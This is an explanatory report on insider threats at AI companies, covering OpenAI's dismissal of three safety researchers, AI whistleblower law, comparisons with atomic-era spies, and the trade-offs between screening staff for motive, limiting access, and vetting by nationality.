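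On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond their mandate and said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies as it went along. They feared that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to embed outside auditors as it had promised, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and keep talking openly with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting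 lines now are", according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the decisions were unrelated to raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It also said that it had championed the researchers' voices and placed enormous trust in them, that it usually keeps employment matters private, and that it did not think a public exchange would resolve anything. But it agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, should commit to keeping models monitorable, and said it was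 finalising contracts with outside assessors.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or what the further breach of trust was. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told the Journal that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself, and that Signal was unapproved but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

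An employer can have good legal reasons for such silence, so it doesn't show that the stated reasons were a pretext. But without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke a clear rule, misjudged an unclear one or were fired for being troublesome. In a post carried by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes he was fired for his months of warnings about monitoring. The disappearing messages are ambiguous too. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, but they also erase the record that could have shown whether a conversation was innocent.

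The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators, and the researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from that pledge.

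The terms partly support them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and may speak only to certain people. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of Apollo's reports, but an employee who warns an assessor can't count on the warning reaching the public.

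California sued OpenAI on 16 November over what it called inadequate safeguards. The attorney general blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls. The suit may reveal more about how the company handled its safety staff's concerns, but the reported allegations are about how it tested its models, not why it dismissed the three.

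### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers over alleged leaks. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who worked on controlling AI systems that might become more capable than people, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

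Aschenbrenner later said in an interview, summarised by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and technical secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He said that he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and that human resources then gave him an official warning. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a mirror of the same post, adds that OpenAI told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

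The official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a document outside the company. He called it a harmless brainstorming paper and said he had sent it to three external researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI said in July 2024 that it did not dismiss him over the security concerns he had raised.

If Aschenbrenner's account is right, his belief about who should hold advanced AI made him want more secrecy. According to The Indian Express, other OpenAI staff had complained to leaders and the board for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's technology too easily. A strong belief about who should hold AI is therefore a poor sign that someone will give it away, because some of the people with the strongest views are trying to prevent that.

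### Open letters, resignation and the law

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They asked for protection from retaliation, an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators, a culture of open criticism and an end to agreements that silence staff, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. OpenAI answered that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

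One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His choice shows that a belief about safety can outweigh a large sum of money, and that someone can take that risk without handing over any technology.

Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter released in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, that called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Wang put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading companies. Even if her guess is too high, the belief is too common to be much help in identifying the few who might betray secrets.

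Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September. He warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", The Standard reported. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. His resignation drew attention from lawmakers, and Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then endorsed the idea of pacing. Their companies may not slow down much in practice, but Coxon got his concerns heard publicly within days by resigning and speaking openly.

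Staff who want to report a danger without resigning have less protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report lawbreaking, but the risks the 2024 signers feared were not yet illegal, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap. A federal bill would go further, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

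| | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade-secret immunity (2016) | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act |
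| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities and violations, including a failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal officials, Congress or a supervisor |

SB 53 also bars companies from using contracts or policies to block protected reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who reported and give directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employees who win a lawsuit can recover their legal fees. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly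 committee analysis.

None of these rules protects someone who gives confidential information to a journalist or a nonprofit such as METR. SB 53 might cover a warning to an OpenAI executive with power to act, but it probably would not cover messages to Greenblatt, regardless of their content. A researcher working with outside evaluators therefore depends mainly on the employer's permission, and can lose their job if that permission is unclear. This is a good reason for the clear rules that the three researchers requested.

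### How far the comparison with Theodore Hall holds

Hall's case is a precedent for a scientist secretly acting on a belief about who should hold a dangerous technology. But today's safety researchers mostly have different fears, and they have many more ways to act on them lawfully.

Hall feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons. No company has a comparable monopoly on AI, since several have similar models and open models are not far behind. An insider could still fear that one company or state will pull far ahead. OpenAI's leaders have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", and an insider who agreed could conclude, much as Hall did, that giving secrets to a rival would make the world safer.

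Hall's remedy makes sense for someone who fears a monopoly, but most of the safety researchers described here had a different fear. Wang said her "overriding concern" was that AI development was moving too fast. Secretly giving a model to another developer, as Hall's reasoning would suggest, would add a competitor and probably speed up the race.

Hall was 19 when he approached the Soviets, while the three OpenAI researchers were between 27 and 32. Young researchers at AI companies may have unusual responsibility and few family obligations, which could make a drastic step easier. But Klaus Fuchs was about 30 when he volunteered and Allan Nunn May was in his thirties when he spied, so even the atomic spies were not all very young.

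Today's insiders may be able to give away more than Hall could. He described how the bomb worked, but the Soviet Union still needed plutonium, factories and years of work to build one. Stolen model weights would be a finished product for anyone with enough computing power. Not every safety researcher can copy the weights, and access is not evidence that someone wants to misuse it.

Secrecy was much stricter in 1944, when even the bomb project's existence was secret. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late that year, once it seemed clear that Germany would not build a bomb, and had to keep his reasons from his colleagues. By contrast, Balesni could post publicly while working at OpenAI that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Whatever OpenAI's reasons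 were, their dismissals less than a month later may make others doubt that they can speak freely. Model designs are also still secret, so an employee who thinks one is dangerous may be unable to explain why in public.

Hall also trusted the Soviet Union, the recipient of his secrets. An AI researcher who distrusts an employer can turn to evaluators such as METR, which want to examine advanced models and are not competing to build them. The closest parallel to Hall would be an employee who secretly sends technology to a rival company that seems more responsible. But that employee could usually join the rival and legally bring general skills, as researchers often do.

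The biggest difference between Hall and AI researchers is that the researchers have more lawful alternatives. Hall could not publish an open letter about the bomb or resign and explain himself to reporters. AI researchers can campaign publicly, report some dangers to the authorities and move to another employer, though they may lose money or a career by doing so.

### Whether blocked channels make secret transfer likelier

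Closing these channels would plausibly increase the risk. Someone who thinks everyone's life is at stake may consider losing a job, or even going to prison, minor by comparison. If managers ignore the warning and colleagues who spoke up lose their jobs, secret action may seem the only option left. Hall's argument made sense only if the Allied governments would not tell Moscow about the bomb, and Nunn May, by his own account, stopped spying once governments became more open.

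Wilder gives some psychological support for this view. She counts long-held rage over a perceived injustice among the hidden crises that can push a vulnerable person into spying or leaking, and says online admirers can encourage someone to leak "for the greater good". A dissenter who feels unfairly punished could have both rage and admirers. But Wilder adds that people online can also offer balanced views and point someone in crisis towards legal options. Outside safety researchers could do the same for a worried employee. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, the most worried employees may lose contact with the people best able to talk them out of acting recklessly.

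The best argument on the other side comes from the atomic project. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman to restrain the use of the bomb against Japan. They sent the petition through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it. None of the signers is known to have gone to the Soviets in response. Hall is not known to have raised his concerns with anyone in authority before he went to the Soviets, and Fuchs decided to inform them as soon as he learned what his work was for, so better channels for raising concerns might not have stopped either man.

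A channel for raising concerns also doesn't guarantee agreement. Niels Bohr got to make his case to Roosevelt and Churchill but failed to persuade them. An employee who is certain that a project will end in catastrophe may find a polite refusal no easier to accept than being ignored.

Insiders who cannot get safety concerns heard at work seem more likely to leak to journalists or talk to safety groups without authorisation than to secretly pass technology to a rival or a state. Leaking is enough for someone who wants the public to know about a danger. An insider who gives the technology to another developer must also believe that the recipient would use it more safely, or that two holders are safer than one. Being ignored could remove a reason for restraint in someone who already believes this, but it does not create the belief.

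## Whether motive or access should guide precautions

Employers can try to prevent betrayal by looking for staff who might have a motive, or by limiting what any one person can take. People who favour the first approach watch for debts, grievances, foreign job offers and strong beliefs. Those who favour the second answer that thousands of loyal employees have these too, so a company should focus more on who could steal its secrets than on who might want to.

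### The case for each approach

The cases of Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen support looking for motives. Their jobs gave both men access to much of what they sold, so limits on access might not have stopped them. But Ames spent far more than his salary could explain, and the FBI never asked Hanssen to fill in a financial disclosure form. A check of either man's finances might well have raised questions. Still, sudden wealth is a sign that someone is already spying. Before he began spying in April 1985, Ames had debts from a divorce, as a great many people do.

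Help Net Security's *Identifying risky candidates* (2025) advises employers to keep looking for changes in behaviour after hiring, because motives and circumstances change. It also warns that a single red flag isn't enough to label anyone a risk, and that a person who shows several may need help or be under someone else's control.

Linwei Ding's case better supports limiting access. He had no publicly known debt or grievance when he began uploading Google's files, and he hid from Google that a Chinese start-up had offered him a job. A block on sending work files to personal accounts could have stopped him, whatever his reasons. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, recommends that AI developers start by listing their proprietary data and who has access to it. He says some of the smaller companies he has counselled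 hadn't thought about the problem at all.

Access rules fail too. SC Media's *How to develop a proactive insider risk program* points out that monitoring software often raises no alert when an employee opens a file they are allowed to open but don't normally need. In the OpenAI case, Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly had no clearance for the conference room where prosecutors say he planted a recorder. If so, the rule didn't keep him out, although OpenAI's security staff found the device within two days.

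### A screen for an invented company

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, five of whom will one day betray its secrets. The company screens everyone, combining debts, grievances, foreign offers and strong beliefs into one score. The screen flags 80% of the future betrayers and 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a real screen can do this well.

The screen flags four of the five betrayers. It also flags 5% of the other 4,995 employees, or about 250 innocent people. A better screen might be ten times more specific, meaning that it wrongly flags only 0.5% of the innocent:

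| | First screen | Screen ten times more specific |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayers flagged | 4 | 4 |
| Betrayers missed | 1 | 1 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 250 | About 25 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a betrayer | 1.6%, or about 1 in 64 | 14%, or about 1 in 7 |

Even with the better screen, six of every seven people flagged are innocent. Innocent employees outnumber the five betrayers by almost a thousand to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them adds more people than correctly flagging most of the betrayers.

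The example probably makes the screen look more useful than it would be, because it assumes that one employee in 1,000 will betray the company. Taylor and Snow put the figure for Americans with access to classified information at fewer than one in 100,000. At that rate, 20 such companies would have about one betrayer in total, and the first screen would flag about 5,000 innocent people while having an 80% chance of catching the betrayer. The rate at AI companies could be higher, since governments vet people before giving them clearances and Taylor and Snow could count only known spies.

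A company could run a second check on the people it had flagged. If that check were just as accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about three betrayers and 12 or 13 innocent people would remain, few enough to investigate carefully. This is the best argument for waiting until several signs appear together. But the mistakes are usually related. A divorce, for example, can bring debt, drinking and trouble at work at once, so an innocent person going through one may fail both checks.

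How the company responds to a flag also matters. A friendly conversation does little harm to an innocent employee, but taking 250 people off their projects would give each of them a new grievance.

Looking for motives is more practical if the company first limits access, because there are far fewer people to examine. If only 50 people can copy the model weights, the first screen wrongly flags two or three of them, and the company has time to investigate each case properly.

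### What RAND recommends against insiders

RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. The report treats the weights as the most important thing to protect because a thief who has them can use the model almost without restraint. Its immediate recommendations include authorising fewer people to access the weights, setting up an insider threat program, and hiring outsiders to test the defences by acting as attackers. According to SecurityWeek, the report also says companies should keep the weights encrypted except inside a heavily protected part of the computer that runs the model.

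Reducing the number of people with access works the same way whether an insider is motivated by debt, patriotism or a belief that the AI model should be open source because it belongs to the public. It is particularly useful against insiders with that belief, because they have no buyer or handler for investigators to notice.

Access to research methods is harder to limit than access to weights, which can sit on a few secured servers. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that know-how exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. It identifies 44 ways of stealing such knowledge, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means people learn only what their own work requires.

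Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security and leave companies to decide which level each secret needs. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary good practice. The top two, meant to defend against highly capable states, could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years and need government help. So even a plan built around access involves close scrutiny of people once the secret is valuable enough.

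Researchers have reason to resist limits on access. AI companies inherited an open culture from universities, and people who can't see each other's work have fewer chances to improve it or to notice that it is dangerous. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. But broad access has become riskier. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository whose size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves. AI agents can now search that much code quickly. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the model weights are not in the shared one.

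### Measures for particular motives

Employers can also try to weaken a motive without guessing who has it:

| Measure | Motive | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with debt | Money, when the person needs it | John Walker, William Bell and Brian Regan all had money trouble before they spied | Won't satisfy someone who wants to be rich |
| Fair treatment of grievances | Resentment and hurt pride | Edward Lee Howard turned to the KGB after the CIA abruptly dismissed him | Most people who are angry at an employer never betray it |
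| Disclosure of outside offers | Ambition and recruitment by states | Ding hid a job offer, and Charles Lieber hid a contract | A determined thief will lie |
| Protected channels for dissent | Beliefs about safety | Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon spoke out without handing over technology | Klaus Fuchs would probably not have used one |

The evidence comes from individual cases, and no known published trial has tested whether any of these measures reduces espionage. Their advantage is that a company can offer them to everyone. A loan helps even an employee who was never going to spy, whereas an investigation may turn that employee against the company.

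Help with debt might have prevented Ames's first sale, but it would not have satisfied his desire for wealth two months later. Engineers at leading AI companies are less likely to be in real financial need, so such help may matter more for cleaners, contractors and junior staff, some of whom can enter the same rooms as the engineers.

The critical-path model gives some support for treating employees fairly, since it includes the employer's response among the causes of betrayal. An employer can also explain a dismissal properly and hear an appeal at little expense, and can still end the dismissed employee's access at once.

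Rules on reporting outside offers work only if honest people are willing to follow them. A researcher who reports an invitation from abroad and then loses her place on a project will probably not report the next one. It makes sense for employers to ask about paid work for anyone else, foreign or American, since Anthony Levandowski took Google's file to an American start-up. Outside offers are common in AI and are very weak evidence of a problem. A hidden second job is stronger evidence, though people also hide jobs for innocent reasons.

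Training can help staff recognise an approach before it becomes an offer. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario from OpenAI's training sessions in which a friendly stranger with a child at a playground keeps asking an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. Anthropic and Google have warned their staff about similar approaches. Such training is much more useful against recruitment than against volunteers, who make the first approach themselves.

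Channels for dissent may help employees who are worried about safety, within the limits of whistleblower law, but they offer little to an employee who wants the weights published. A confidential place to report threats would address coercion, which is missing from the table. A frightened employee who has not yet handed anything over should be much easier to help than the Project Slammer prisoners who had wanted to stop spying.

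### Screening by nationality

Some officials want companies or laboratories to exclude people by nationality. In January 2026 eleven US senators urged the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. They argued that vetting individuals can't be enough because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, according to NewKerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). Mint reported that several Trump administration officials have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability and alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing.

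The strongest part of this argument is that the Chinese state could threaten an employee's parents in China, however loyal the employee is. But a naturalised American may also have parents there, and a Chinese citizen may have no one the state could threaten. A legal duty to help the state also doesn't show how many people abroad obey it. Citizenship is therefore a poor guide to the particular circumstances that create the danger.

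A ban would also affect a large part of the field. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. It also cites a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Neither figure measures citizenship, and the companies don't publish their own numbers.

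These figures make nationality a much worse screen than the invented one. If 38% of the 5,000 employees had a first degree from China and the company excluded them all, it would lose 1,900 people. Even if all five betrayers were among them, the other 1,895 would be innocent.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act bars employers from discriminating by national origin, and US immigration law generally stops them from turning away citizens, permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship status. Both laws make exceptions for certain restrictions that the federal government imposes. Screening must also comply with background-check and privacy laws, as The National Law Review's *How Employers Can Protect Against AI-Enabled Candidate Fraud* notes.

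Export rules, however, sometimes require employers to consider nationality. Letting a "foreign person" in the United States see controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence. The government's policy is to refuse licences to share technical data about weapons with Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep some employees away from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but let them do other work.

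The export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding had been a permanent resident for a year when he began uploading files, so a restriction based on those rules wouldn't have covered him. It probably wouldn't have covered Alfozan either, since he was due for a citizenship interview and citizenship applicants normally need permanent residence.

Just Security recommends that companies look at a person's contacts and conduct instead of nationality, and examine people more closely the more harm their access could do. The idea comes from a US arms-export rule under which nationality alone does not bar access. Employers following the rule look for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality, but a careless check of contacts would flag mostly the same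 people, because almost anyone with family in Shanghai has continuing contact with Chinese nationals.

California law complicates such checks. An employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works on countering economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. That makes sense for spies, who could use the assessment to learn what investigators know. But an innocent applicant can't correct a mistake in a report she never sees, and the invented example suggests that most people under suspicion would be innocent.

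The likely loss of staff is hard to estimate. After the China Initiative, many scientists of Chinese descent said they had considered leaving, and Beijing is recruiting. In discussing federal research grants, FAS argues that a scientist denied a grant over affiliations still has the idea and has more reason to take it elsewhere, in rare cases to a foreign military. That seems likely for at least a few people, though FAS's point concerns grant applicants more than well-paid engineers.

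### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a nationality rule on Anthropic, requiring a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A week before the department imposed them, a presidential memorandum had directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". If the agencies do so, companies would get information they can't collect themselves, although applicants might find it even harder to challenge an error.

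The companies have been hiring people who used to catch spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs:

| Counterintelligence hires | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

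The increase began before Alfozan's arrest in October 2026, so that case can't have caused all of it. The figures also measure effort and don't show whether the new staff have prevented any thefts.

OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, a longtime FBI official, to run corporate security in August 2025. A year later it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to Reuters. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from November that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence to monitor its own staff, and says it vets employees strictly. Meta keeps its most advanced AI laboratory in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Most of these measures limit or monitor access.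 The companies have disclosed much less about their vetting, including what they ask applicants and how many they reject.

Checks for false identities don't depend on motive. Anthropic wrote in a filing with US regulators that it expects to "continue to be targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Honest applicants are much less likely to use a forged document or someone else's face than to be in debt or angry, so identity checks should produce fewer false alarms than screening for motive. Some impostors still pass. TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam* describes a man who used a stolen identity to get through a video interview and a background check in 2025. Exabeam, which sells security monitoring and so benefits from telling the story, says its systems flagged him on his first day.

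Senior executives are harder to check. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think the company lost any secrets. Ma reports that Eric O'Neill, a former FBI operative, told Fortune that companies should give colleagues a way to step in when the boss won't listen. Screening that focuses on junior engineers or foreign staff would miss the people with the widest access.

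Washington's responses since October have mostly addressed other problems. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has until early February 2027 to send him recommendations, and its chairman, Jay Clayton, has called AI incident reporting a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its committees cover reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported, and none deals specifically with vetting staff. The main bills lawmakers promoted after the Nvidia affair would control chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.
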